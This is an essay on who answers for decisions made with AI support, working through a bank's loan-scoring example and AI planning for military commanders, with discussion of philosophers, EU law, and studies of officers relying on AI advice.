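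The two calculations differ only in the weight they give to the baker's losses. If a pound lost by the baker counts as *w* pounds lost by the bank, the loan is worth 120 − 160*w*. The system's designers set *w* at zero, and the recommendation would change if *w* exceeded 0.75. A manager who approves the loan on the system's recommendation therefore accepts that the baker's losses matter less than three-quarters as much as the bank's, even if the screen didn't show them.

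A cut-off can hide the same judgement. Lending is worthwhile above a 90.9% chance of repayment if only the bank's money counts, and above 92.3% if the baker's losses count in full. A manager who sees only the words "above threshold" can't tell which cut-off the system used.

The bank may still have been right to lend. If we count the baker's losses when the loan fails, we should also count the baker's gains when it succeeds, and a gain of £44 would make the expected value positive again. The baker might also say they were entitled to take the risk. But somebody had to decide whose gains and losses to include, and the designers did so before the manager opened the file.

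The manager can commit to following a policy of relying on the system, but the committee is in a better position to defend that policy. The £120 disappears if the true chance of repayment is 90.9% instead of 92%. A branch that makes a hundred of these loans should expect eight defaults if the system's estimate is right, and about nine if the loans only break even. Chance alone will often move the number by three in either direction, so the manager could work for years without finding out which is true. Head office could find out from several thousand loans.

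### Whose decision it is

In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) argues that hidden value judgements are the main problem that decision support creates for responsibility. Most writing on responsibility gaps concerns machines that act for people, such as autonomous weapons, where it may be hard to find anyone to blame. With decision support, a person still makes the final decision, but it becomes unclear whose values the decision expresses. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap, and thinks it occurs when a tool's values significantly influence a decision and the person deciding has not endorsed them.

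In Zeiser's example, a recruiter called Susan cares about diversity and team spirit, and likes hard workers but is wary of workaholics. If she reads every application herself, her choice reflects these views. If she follows software that ranks the candidates, and doesn't know how it weighs experience against education, the choice is less hers, even if the software happens to reflect her values, because she didn't know which values it reflected. Zeiser's gap can remain after somebody has signed off a decision, unlike Walton's similarly named "attributive gap".

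Zeiser considers three ways for people to keep ownership of their decisions. Designers could show users the system's values to endorse or reject, let users adjust those values, or have the system supply only descriptions. In the bakery case, the system could display the weight it gives the baker's losses, provide a control for changing that weight, or show only the 92%.

Adjustable values would cause trouble in a bank. If one manager set the weight at 0.5 and another at 1, the same application would be worth £40 in one branch and −£40 in the other. The bank could approve one bakery and refuse an identical one in the same town, and the refused bakery would have a fair complaint.

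Supplying only the 92% would leave more of the decision to the manager, but Zeiser points out that descriptions also depend on value judgements. For example, someone had to decide whether a business that pays late but in full counts as having repaid. Suppose the designers counted late payers as defaulters, and late payers make up a quarter of the 8%. If late payment costs nobody anything, the real chance of a loss is 6%, and the loan is worth £220 even with the baker's losses counted in full. Designers also choose which past loans to include and how to correct for earlier discrimination. Zeiser accepts that everyone must rely on other people's evidence to some extent, and suggests that ownership may be a matter of degree.

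This ideal of ownership suits a doctor or a judge better than a branch manager, who isn't supposed to lend according to personal values. If the credit committee decided to ignore borrowers' losses, recorded the decision and told the managers, the loans would reflect the committee's judgement. The committee would own the decision even if a manager applied it reluctantly. The gap in ownership is more serious if the weight given to borrowers' losses came with the software and nobody at the bank knows about it. The loans may then reflect the judgement of an engineer at the supplier, who perhaps never thought about borrowers.

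So the bank should at least be able to name the person who chose the weight. If it can't, the committee can still blame the manager for a bad loan, but neither the committee nor the manager can explain why the baker's losses didn't matter.

### Taking a system's word for it

Someone who signs may be willing to take the blame, but Babushkina argues in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe* that this willingness is only part of being responsible. People who use AI outsource part of their thinking, and they can be ready to accept punishment for a bad decision without having done much to prevent it. A manager who says "I'll take the blame if this goes wrong" has made a commitment but has not yet considered whether the bakery will repay.

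In Babushkina's example, you must decide whether to adopt an animal you can't see. An AI system examines its photograph and reports how likely it is to be a dog. The system has a high success rate, but only because every wolf in the photographs used to develop it was standing in snow. It may mistake a wolf photographed on grass for a dog, and if you bring that wolf home, your family may get hurt. Babushkina thinks you have a moral duty to ask whether the output is a good reason to believe the animal is a dog. If it isn't, you don't yet know enough to decide.

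Babushkina goes further, arguing that a correct belief based on such a system is largely luck, and that nobody should use AI for decisions without another way of checking the truth. That seems too strict for lending. The bank needs to know only that about 92% of businesses like the bakery repay, not that the bakery itself will, and it can test this on old loans. The family, however, has no way of knowing that the system relied on the snow, a misleading cue like the rulers in the skin-cancer photographs.

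In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) describe a lack of failure signals in AI systems. A radiologist who sees that a patient has not held their breath during an MRI scan will pause, because the image would be inaccurate. An AI system usually gives no such warning and can be highly confident in a wildly wrong answer, so they argue that users struggle to decide when to trust it and when to question it. A manager who has promised to follow the system's ratings "unless something looks wrong" needs a way to notice errors.

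### Explanations that give reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that unexplained recommendations threaten accountability too. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because a hiring system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but an outside body has accredited it and Herbert has good reason to trust it. Baum and colleagues argue that people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they can know. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her, so they conclude that he is not directly responsible for the discrimination.

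By the same argument, the bank's manager is responsible for approving a loan, but perhaps not for treating the baker's losses as worthless. But people can be at fault for their ignorance, as Baum and colleagues accept. A manager who has used the system for five years without ever asking what it leaves out might deserve some blame.

Baum and colleagues also imagine that Herbert had put April among his top three candidates, for good but inconclusive reasons, before the system excluded her. He can't tell whether the system is biased or has detected something he missed. They say his decision is arbitrary either way. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation either is pointless, because the person already agreed with it, or undermines the person's responsibility.

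This argument overstates the problem when the manager and the system both have known track records. A manager who is right 80% of the time has good reason to follow a system that is right 90% of the time when they disagree, and can be more confident when they agree. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes help, but note that one is hard to establish for a task like choosing the best applicant.

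Baum and colleagues propose that systems give reasons as a human expert would. The explanation should state which considerations counted for and against the recommendation, how strongly, and whether any of them weakened or cancelled another. The person using the system could then identify what kind of disagreement they have with it. In a disagreement of fact, a manager might think that a bakery's turnover is £400,000 while the system has recorded £340,000. In what they call a disagreement of relation, the manager and the system have the same facts but differ on what those facts support.

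For example, suppose Herbert and the system both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the value of the degree and as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has low standards, thinks it shows that April comes from a useful family. If the system reported only that it would have recommended April if not for the bribe, Herbert wouldn't know which of these roles the bribe had played. He needs to know because he agrees that it cancels the value of the degree but not that it reflects badly on her character.

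The hidden weight in the bakery case is also a disagreement of relation, but an explanation could easily omit it. Baum and colleagues want explanations to be short and to begin with the most relevant reasons. The baker's losses had a weight of zero, so they didn't influence the recommendation and wouldn't appear among those reasons. The manager would learn that turnover and rent mattered, but would have to ask what the system had ignored to discover that the losses had no weight.

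Baum and colleagues admit that a system may not contain anything like a reasoning process, or that people may be unable to extract or follow it. They suggest building a simpler model that gives similar recommendations in similar cases, and taking the reasons from that model. These reasons would be approximate, which matters more to someone investigating the system for bias than to a manager looking for reasons to lend.

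### When the reasons run out

Sometimes a full list of reasons doesn't settle which option to choose. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) discusses cases in which the reasons make neither option better but don't make them equally good either. Raz's example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist.

A bank can face such a choice too. Suppose the branch has money for only one more loan, and both the bakery and a children's nursery qualify. The bakery would be slightly more profitable, while the nursery would help local parents return to work. If the two loans were exactly equal in value, an extra £50 of profit from the bakery would settle the choice. It probably wouldn't, which suggests that the loans are not equal and that the bank's reasons don't determine which one to make.

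A system that has to rank the loans will put one of them first anyway, because its designers have given it a way to combine every consideration into a single number. Kozlovski warns that this can impose an order that the options don't have. He imagines a meal-planning system that chooses a banana over a pear "because of its creaminess". Creaminess is a good reason to eat a banana, but it doesn't explain why the system rejected the pear. Similarly, a memo might give the manager five sound reasons to lend to the bakery without explaining why the system ranked the nursery lower.

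Kozlovski thinks the explanations proposed by Baum and colleagues may be enough for accountability, since they can show that the system didn't rely on clearly bad reasons. But the manager couldn't use them to justify choosing the bakery over the nursery, and the choice wouldn't express the manager's own values. With good reasons on both sides, the manager may also see no basis for challenging the ranking, and so give up a choice that was theirs to make.

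One way to choose is to make the question more precise. The manager might decide that "the best loan" means the one least likely to default within a year. The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes another way, committing to one of the options. She argues that when options are "on a par", committing to one gives a person a new reason to favour it. If the manager commits the branch to supporting childcare, that commitment is a reason to choose the nursery now and to look favourably on a childminder next quarter.

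This is an appealing account of how a decision can belong to someone even though the reasons didn't require it. Chang applies it only to options that are already on a par, which limits the danger that people could use it to justify any choice they felt strongly about. A manager couldn't use it to justify lending to a bankrupt friend, for example. But the baker might still resent being refused a loan because of a manager's idea of what the branch should stand for. In a hierarchy, it may be fairer for the committee to make such commitments and tell applicants about them.

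Kozlovski mentions a proposal that AI systems should make no recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice, but he worries that they would be of little use if such cases are common. A bank could instead have its system return both applications unranked, with the arguments for each, so that the manager would at least know there was a choice to make.

### Arguing with the system

A manager might understand a recommendation better by disputing it. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a system for this and tested it on graduate admissions. Participants judged whether a US university should admit an applicant, and a simple statistical model made its own prediction. Participants used sliders to show how much each item, such as grades or recommendation letters, counted for or against admission. They then saw the model's figures beside their own and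 could dispute any of them in a chat run by a language model, GPT-3.5.

The system could change its figures in response to the participant's argument. The language model scored the argument from 0 to 1, and the system took a weighted average of its own figure and the participant's. The weight on the participant's figure was *S*/(1 − *U* + *S*), where *S* is the strength of the argument and *U* is the model's uncertainty. For example, the model might count an applicant's grades as +13 points and the participant might count them as −5. With an uncertainty of 0.2 and an argument score of 0.8, the two figures would get equal weight and the model's would fall to +4.

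Ma and colleagues compared 48 people who used this system with 51 who saw the model's prediction and a conventional explanation, and 54 who had no AI. The people who could argue were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the explanation group. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly from that of the group without AI. When the model was wrong, the people who could argue adopted its answer 47% of the time, compared with 65% for the explanation group. The two groups were about equally likely to reject the model's answer when it was right. Fifteen of the 48 noticed that the model favoured American applicants over Asian ones.

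The researchers chose difficult cases in which the model was right only about half the time, so people had little to lose by ignoring it. The result might be different for a system that is right 90% of the time. The participants were not admissions officers, and each judged only four applicants. The median decision took 236 seconds with the arguing system and 33 seconds with the explanation. At those speeds, a manager with forty files would need more than two and a half hours instead of 22 minutes.

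The experiment gives stronger evidence that arguing helps people keep to their own judgement than that it helps them commit to the system's. Participants who could argue typically moved less than a tenth of the way from their first estimate to the model's, while those who saw only an explanation typically moved just over half the way. One participant wondered whether the AI had changed its opinion because of what they said or because it was programmed to. The doubt was reasonable, since the system revised its estimate by averaging the two figures.

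The sliders may be the most useful part of the design for a bank, because a slider labelled "losses to the borrower" and set at zero would show the manager what a short explanation is likely to leave out.

### A signature that someone could withhold

Hill is more concerned with what the person who signs can know and do. Hill's "formation–authorisation gap" is the difference between the grounds a sound commitment requires and those the person authorising it can obtain, understand and challenge. This gap can be small even if nobody understands the system, as long as the committee has the test results, known weaknesses and remaining doubts. If someone has cut the doubts from the summary, the gap can be large even when the system gives a full explanation.

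Hill holds that proper authorisation requires an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. A loan that goes through automatically unless the manager objects doesn't meet this standard, and neither does one whose file records who signed but not why. When the manager can't get adequate grounds, Hill suggests that reducing the commitment may be better than producing more documents. For example, the bank could lend the baker enough to fit out the shop and decide about the rest after six months' trading.

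Hill also accepts that people can exercise authority in advance, by approving the objectives and limits of an automated process. This suits a policy of reliance, since the committee can approve the system for certain loans and then answer for that policy and its exceptions. The danger is that managers gradually start using the system for purposes the committee didn't approve. A committee that approved it for existing customers may find a year later that managers are using it for new customers.

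Hill offers a theory and no data, but the theory makes a testable prediction that committees will make more poorly grounded decisions when they receive fewer of the original doubts, even if the analysis was equally good. Hill also acknowledges that human involvement doesn't always help. In a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did no better on average than whichever of the two was better alone. A power to refuse could therefore make the bank's decisions less accurate, while making it clearer who is committed to them.

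### When the score is itself the decision

European law has had to settle whether a person who receives a score really makes the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then people can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

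In case C-634/21, a bank refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while its clients made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

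The Court was worried that applicants would otherwise have no protection. The bank could not explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision that it claimed not to have made. The ruling puts some of the duty to explain on the party that chose the weights. It protects only individuals, though, so it could help a baker who trades in their own name but not one who borrows through a limited company.

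The ruling is about data protection, and doesn't imply that a manager who relies heavily on a score has made no decision. The agency and the bank may each have made one. But the Court looked at how much influence the score had in practice, and didn't treat it as mere information just because the lender was formally free to ignore it.

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for the person who oversees an AI system. It classes most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, watch for automation bias and overrule a result. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act, passed in 2024, originally applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2026, but in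 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

These duties should make it easier for a manager to disagree with a rating, but they do not clearly require anyone to tell the manager which value judgements the system makes. A bank could arguably comply by training its managers to interpret a 92% chance of repayment and giving them a button to reject the loan, without telling them that the approval does not account for the baker's losses.

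### Overriding and committing

A manager who accepted the rating when they could have rejected it has not necessarily committed to it. They may have been busy, or afraid of being blamed for departing from it. If overriding the system requires a page of explanation and accepting its rating takes one click, the committee can infer very little from an acceptance about what the manager thought.

A manager who never overrides the system may still be committed to its output. Pettit's cyclist controls a routine ride home by being ready to notice a wrong turn, and a manager can control routine approvals in the same way. Their commitment depends on whether they would have refused a loan if there had been a good reason to. The bank could test this by adding a few files with an obvious fault, such as an expired lease, and giving them favourable ratings. A manager who approves them all has the power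 to override the system but isn't really using it.

Reliance on AI may also weaken this power over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study by Wessel in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers' finances, and about how to do the work unaided, as they relied more on AI. They also cite research that found auditors who had mainly worked with support systems were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. The first study relies on self-reports, but both suggest that managers could keep the authority to refuse a loan after losing much of their ability to tell when they should.

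An override also affects only one loan. Suppose the manager rejects the bakery's loan because a default would ruin the baker. The system will still give the next borrower's losses a weight of zero, and another manager will probably approve that loan. The first manager has taken a position on the bakery's loan without changing the value judgement behind the recommendation. To change that judgement, the manager needs a way to ask the committee to reconsider the weight, and the committee needs the power to make the supplier change it.

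## Who answers when a commander follows the machine

A military commander may have only minutes to accept or reject a plan, and people may die if the choice is wrong. Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that when an AI system supplies the plan, much of the responsibility passes from the commander to the people who authorise and regulate the system. The commander can still refuse the plan, but may have very little information on which to base that decision.

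### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of Go, 4–1. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more of it than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts would not normally play such a move. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would have played it at one in 10,000. Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, who was judging the match, at first thought the move was bad. He said afterwards that it had made all the earlier stones work together, and later commentators thought it had won the game.

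Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance". The move was decisive, but the experts watching would probably not have played it even if a machine had recommended it. Practice partly explains it, since a later version of the program trained on 4.9 million games against itself. Another reason is that AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and ignored the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one. People like a comfortable lead, partly because it is usually a good sign that they are winning.

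Simpson expects the same thing in military headquarters, where staff officers draft possible plans, called courses of action, and the commander chooses one. Suppose the enemy is fortifying positions on the far side of a town to block a bridge. The staff would normally send infantry, because tanks are easy targets in narrow streets. The system recommends sending a tank. It may have estimated that the town has hardly any enemy infantry in it and that a tank could reach the positions before the enemy finishes fortifying them. But the commander may not be able to see those estimates, and without them the plan looks likely to lose the tank.

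### How responsibility moves

The tank plan goes against accepted tactics whether it is brilliant or foolish, so the commander can't use those tactics to tell which it is. According to Simpson, the commander can go only by how reliable the system's plans are in general. Other people establish that reliability when they test the system, buy it and approve it for operations. So a commander who uses the system as instructed, in the conditions it is meant for, has done what the job requires. If the plan fails, any blame should fall mainly on the people or the organisation that authorised the system.

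Speed can have the same effect. Simpson imagines a ship's gun that must hit 1,000 incoming targets in five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to judge any of them. A navy could use this arrangement to make the operator legally liable for the gun's mistakes, which Simpson thinks would be exploitation.

Although the argument starts with surprising plans, Simpson extends it to ordinary ones, because the authorisation covers everything the system recommends. Praise shifts along with blame, so commanders who are not to blame for the system's bad plans can't take credit for its good ones. Militaries have celebrated commanders such as Napoleon and Nelson for centuries, and Simpson expects the loss of such figures to be a profound shock.

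Writers on the responsibility gap feared that nobody would be responsible for some deaths. Simpson holds that some person or organisation always is, but that they may not be to blame. Suppose human staffs mistake civilians for soldiers in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and a system does so in five. An army that adopts the system knows it will still make some of these mistakes. The army is responsible for them because it chose to accept the risk, but it may have done nothing wrong. For Simpson, this holds only if the risk to civilians is lower than it would be without the system, is as low as the technology allows, and is justified by the expected benefits. The army also may not protect its own soldiers by moving the danger onto civilians.

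Simpson finally considers an objection from medicine, where patients may reasonably care about more than the best result. A patient might refuse a treatment that no one can explain, and accept a worse chance of recovery. Patients are entitled to do this because the risk is theirs, but a commander who rejected a better plan because nobody could explain it would be imposing the extra risk on soldiers who have to obey orders. Simpson therefore concludes that commanders have a duty to follow the system's plan if it is known within their military that the plan will achieve their objectives better, with the least risk to soldiers and civilians.

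Rejecting a machine's output can be disastrous. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, cite the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### What the commander can still judge

The duty to comply depends on knowing that the machine's plan is better, and in the bridge example nobody knows that yet. The commander also knows things that the people who authorised the system could not have known.

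The commander decides whether to attack the town, for what purpose, and whether to consult the system. Simpson accepts that a commander must check that the system suits the situation, but thinks that little remains after that except to accept the recommendation. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler thinks a great deal can go wrong with this check. In one example, an algorithm trained on cities learns to treat certain behaviour as hostile. If an army uses it in the countryside, where people behave that way every day, it will treat them as hostile while working exactly as its designers specified. Filler blames the person who relied on the certificate without considering the context.

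The commander also needs to know what the system is designed to achieve. The rules of Go settle what counts as winning, but Simpson notes that in real life the choice of goal is likely to matter a great deal. Suppose the tank plan has a 90% chance of taking the bridge and would lose 12 lives on average, while the infantry plan has an 88% chance and would lose three. A system that maximises the chance of success will recommend the tank. That recommendation contains a hidden value judgement, like the one in the bakery's rating, that two percentage points are worth nine lives. The commander can reject that judgement without being a better tactician than the machine.

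Simpson counts the ability to explain a decision among the "softer" values that commanders can't trade against results. Wood (2024) notes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Defense Department both treat explainability as relevant to military AI. An explanation could also help the commander take the bridge. If the system showed that its plan assumed there were no enemy infantry in the town, the commander could send a drone to look. Even when a plan contradicts accepted tactics, the commander may have more to go on than the system's general reliability, because the plan may depend on a fact that someone can check in ten minutes.

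A system's overall success rate can also mislead. Suppose its plans worked in 930 of 1,000 exercises: 873 of the 900 where the plan was conventional, but only 57 of the 100 where it surprised the staff. The certificate would show 93%, but the relevant figure for a surprising plan like the tank plan is 57%. If the staff's own plans would have worked in 70 of those 100 exercises, the commander should normally follow the staff and send the infantry. An authorising body could publish both figures, and a commander who has only the overall rate should ask for the rate on surprising plans.

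Both figures may be wrong against a new enemy. Simpson grants this, quoting the military saying that on operations "the enemy has a vote". An enemy who notices single tanks arriving in towns will start to hide infantry there, and a plan that worked in training will become a trap. Armies will also find it hard to learn from results. Simpson points out in a note that if the commander sends the tank and loses it, nobody can find out whether the infantry would have done better.

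Filler draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this uncertainty. Commanders are legally expected to foresee the effects of their weapons reasonably well, so a simpler and more predictable system may be better than a cleverer one that nobody understands. That would rule out many of the plans Simpson thinks will win battles. But Filler also says a commander who refuses a more precise system, and so accepts avoidable deaths, is not innocent. Simpson and Filler would therefore both let commanders use such systems in some cases, and they disagree mainly about who answers for the result.

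### How officers use AI plans

Simpson assumes that officers will give proper weight to a system's certified reliability. Kahn and colleagues tested something close to this in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then got advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

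On the easier aircraft, where everyone could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The trial totals behind these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

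The cadets also appeared to reject correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public, but this figure may be misleading because the analysis seems to include trials where the cadet and the AI already agreed. With five easier aircraft per cadet and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 trials with AI advice, and the analysis contains 516. If it does include trials where they agreed, many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had been right from the start.

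Cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The researchers see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, they had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the description was unrelated to its accuracy. The cadets were still responding to a certificate, as Simpson would want, which makes the honesty and quality of real certificates very important.

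Judging a plan is much harder than identifying an aircraft. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a system running the language model GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for the limits on the team's resources. The team noticed this about half an hour into the game, but one member still deferred to the system, saying "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. In another exercise that month, on a Chinese cyber-attack, neither the students nor the system mentioned Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought was a serious omission.

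Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that systems trained on existing material will be poor at novel situations. They call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model. AlphaGo's Move 37 also shows that a trained program can produce something new, at least in a game with fixed rules that it can play against itself millions of times.

Other officers have deferred much less. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) describes an exercise on 12 November 2025 with 32 officers in two groups. The officers entered their planned moves, and a language model estimated the results. Together the groups finished nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two. The officers repeatedly corrected the model, for example when it underestimated enemy missiles. The model also identified a fuel shortage that the officers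 planning supplies had missed.

Instructors and students who took part wrote the article, and they were keen on the method. The officers checked each result in a discussion of 60 to 90 seconds, though the model typically wrote 800 to 1,200 words. Most people need three to five minutes to read that much, so the officers must have read it beforehand, divided it up or skimmed it. Officers trained on the system's weaknesses could still catch errors they knew to look for, but it is less clear that they would have caught a kind of error nobody had warned them about.

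The US Air Force has run larger trials, called DASH. In the second, in 2025, two companies' systems each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. They were about as accurate as human teams. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the plans would not have worked, and quoted a general who said people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. But each system produced about 300 solutions per problem, so an officer who spent one minute on each would need about five hours to check the options for a single problem.

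The third trial involved American, Canadian and British operators and seven teams of developers. Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best systems produced plans in less than a minute and 97% were viable, while people took about 19 minutes and 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best machines with typical people, and Breaking Defense (2026) says only that at least one of the systems made fewer errors than the humans. The simulation also couldn't fully include the weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. The gap is still large enough to make Simpson's duty to comply look less far-fetched. The trial is weak evidence about unpredictable brilliance, though. If the assessors judged viability by accepted tactics, they would have failed a plan like move 37.

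An AI plan can also read well but be wrong. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes an experiment on 28 November 2025 in which an AI played a whole wargame alone. It produced a coherent story but made critical mistakes in procedure. It followed the rules much better in a later round, when it played alongside people and the organisers had put the rules into a structured format.

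Some officers may prefer to use these systems before there is a plan to follow. According to War on the Rocks, students at the US Marine Corps' staff college used a language model more while analysing the mission than in later planning steps. An officer who asks a system for ideas and then writes the plan is still the plan's author. Simpson's argument applies less to that officer than to one who receives a finished plan and must approve or reject it.

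### What the law expects of a commander

Relying on a machine does not end a commander's legal responsibility. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions require commanders to prevent and punish breaches by their subordinates. Superiors are liable if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have known of it, and did not do everything feasible to stop it. These rules cover human subordinates, not programs. But commanders who order an attack must themselves distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take precautions. Lawyers judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available.

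A reasonable commander can rely on a well-tested instrument, so the system's record may be part of a good defence. But it must also have been reasonable to rely on it for this attack. Under the law, as in Simpson's view, a commander may have made a terrible mistake without being to blame, but the certificate alone doesn't establish that the commander was blameless.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a scenario in which an ally's AI system recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and has never met the people who gathered the intelligence. The legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. The article argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard the commander should meet, and it proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask. One is whether evidence independent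 of the AI shows that the target is lawful. A commander who can answer that question is no longer relying only on the system's general record.

Filler compares AI with other kinds of delegation. If a navy captain is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision, the navy will remove her from command. She remained responsible for the ship while others steered it. Simpson could reply that she was responsible for training that crew, whereas a commander doesn't train the AI. The example may better show that someone can owe an explanation without being to blame. The captain has to account for how she ran the ship either way, and a commander can owe the same kind of account for how they used a system.

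Records could make that account more accurate. People under fire often can't say afterwards what they considered, but Filler points out that a system can record what information it used and which options it rejected. Suppose the tank is lost to infantry hiding in the town. The log might show that a warning about infantry appeared on the commander's screen and that the commander approved the plan four seconds later. Or it might show that the system had the warning and never displayed it. The commander has more to answer for in the first case, and the people who designed and approved the system do in the second. Filler notes that such a record is only evidence, and people still have to use it to hold someone to account. The record may also fail to explain why the system recommended the tank, since the reasons a model gives can differ from what actually produced its output.

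### A missile launch and an adviser

Some researchers define responsibility mathematically so they can prove when a procedure has a responsibility gap. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, start from Harry Frankfurt's formulation of the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. They take "could have done otherwise" to mean that, at some point as events unfolded, the person had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did.

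Their example is launching American nuclear missiles. The President either authorises a launch or doesn't. If the President does, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the keys are 12 feet apart so that one person can't turn both. We can draw this as a tree, with a branch for each possible choice.

To find out who could have prevented a launch, we work backwards. For each person *a*, we mark every end point where there is no launch. Then we mark any earlier point where *a* has an action that leads only to marked points, and repeat until there is nothing more to mark. The marked points, written *win*ₐ(No), are those from which *a* can guarantee no launch. Person *a* is responsible for a launch if the path to it passed through one of these points.

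After a launch, all three people are responsible because any of them could have prevented it, the President by withholding the order or either officer by not turning a key. Now suppose an enemy has attacked, a launch was the right response, and the President refuses to order it. The President could not have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused. So the President isn't responsible for the failure to launch, and neither are the officers. No one is responsible either if the President gives the order and one officer refuses, because that officer couldn't be sure the other would turn the key. Naumov and Tao note that the President would be responsible for refusing under another definition, based on who saw to it that something happened.

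Suppose we add an AI adviser that recommends for or against a launch before the President decides, and the President always follows its recommendation. Who answers for the decision then depends on whether the tree still includes the President's power to disagree.

| | The President could disagree but never does | The President cannot disagree | Neither the President nor the officers can disagree |
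|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible for a launch | President and both officers | Adviser and both officers | Adviser |
| Responsible when the adviser recommends against a launch and there is none | Nobody | Nobody | Adviser |

In the first column, the adviser is never responsible, even if it has determined every decision for ten years. If it had recommended against the launch, the President could still have ordered one. This captures the difference between habitually agreeing and being unable to refuse, but it ignores the adviser's influence. Simpson argues that a commander who can't assess a plan has a choice in name only, which moves us towards the second column. But a President who never refuses hasn't lost the ability to, and would remain responsible under this definition.

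The third column has no gap. Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone knows what has happened so far and there are only two outcomes, a procedure has no gap if and only if every path includes a point where one agent could guarantee either outcome. They call this an "elected dictatorship". The agent can be a machine, since the definition requires only that it has actions and strategies. An army could remove every gap from the launch procedure by giving the whole decision to a program that can't explain itself. Responsibility in this sense means control over the outcome, which is much less than being able to answer for it.

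The basic definition also ignores what people know. If Bob draws the short straw from Alice's hand, he could have avoided it by taking the other one, but he didn't know which was which. Naumov and Tao propose that, when information is incomplete, people are responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. This helps Simpson. If either the tank or the infantry would have taken the bridge, and the commander had no way of telling which, the commander is not responsible for failing to take it. But suppose the attack killed civilians who would have been safe without it. The commander knew how to prevent their deaths, by not attacking, and so is responsible for them even on the stricter definition.

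Both definitions require a guarantee, which people seldom have in war, so they can't fully account for responsibility. Suppose an officer can't cancel a strike but can delay it by a minute, which would cut the risk to civilians from 40% to 1%. If the officer doesn't bother and civilians die, the officer isn't responsible under either definition, because the delay might not have saved them.

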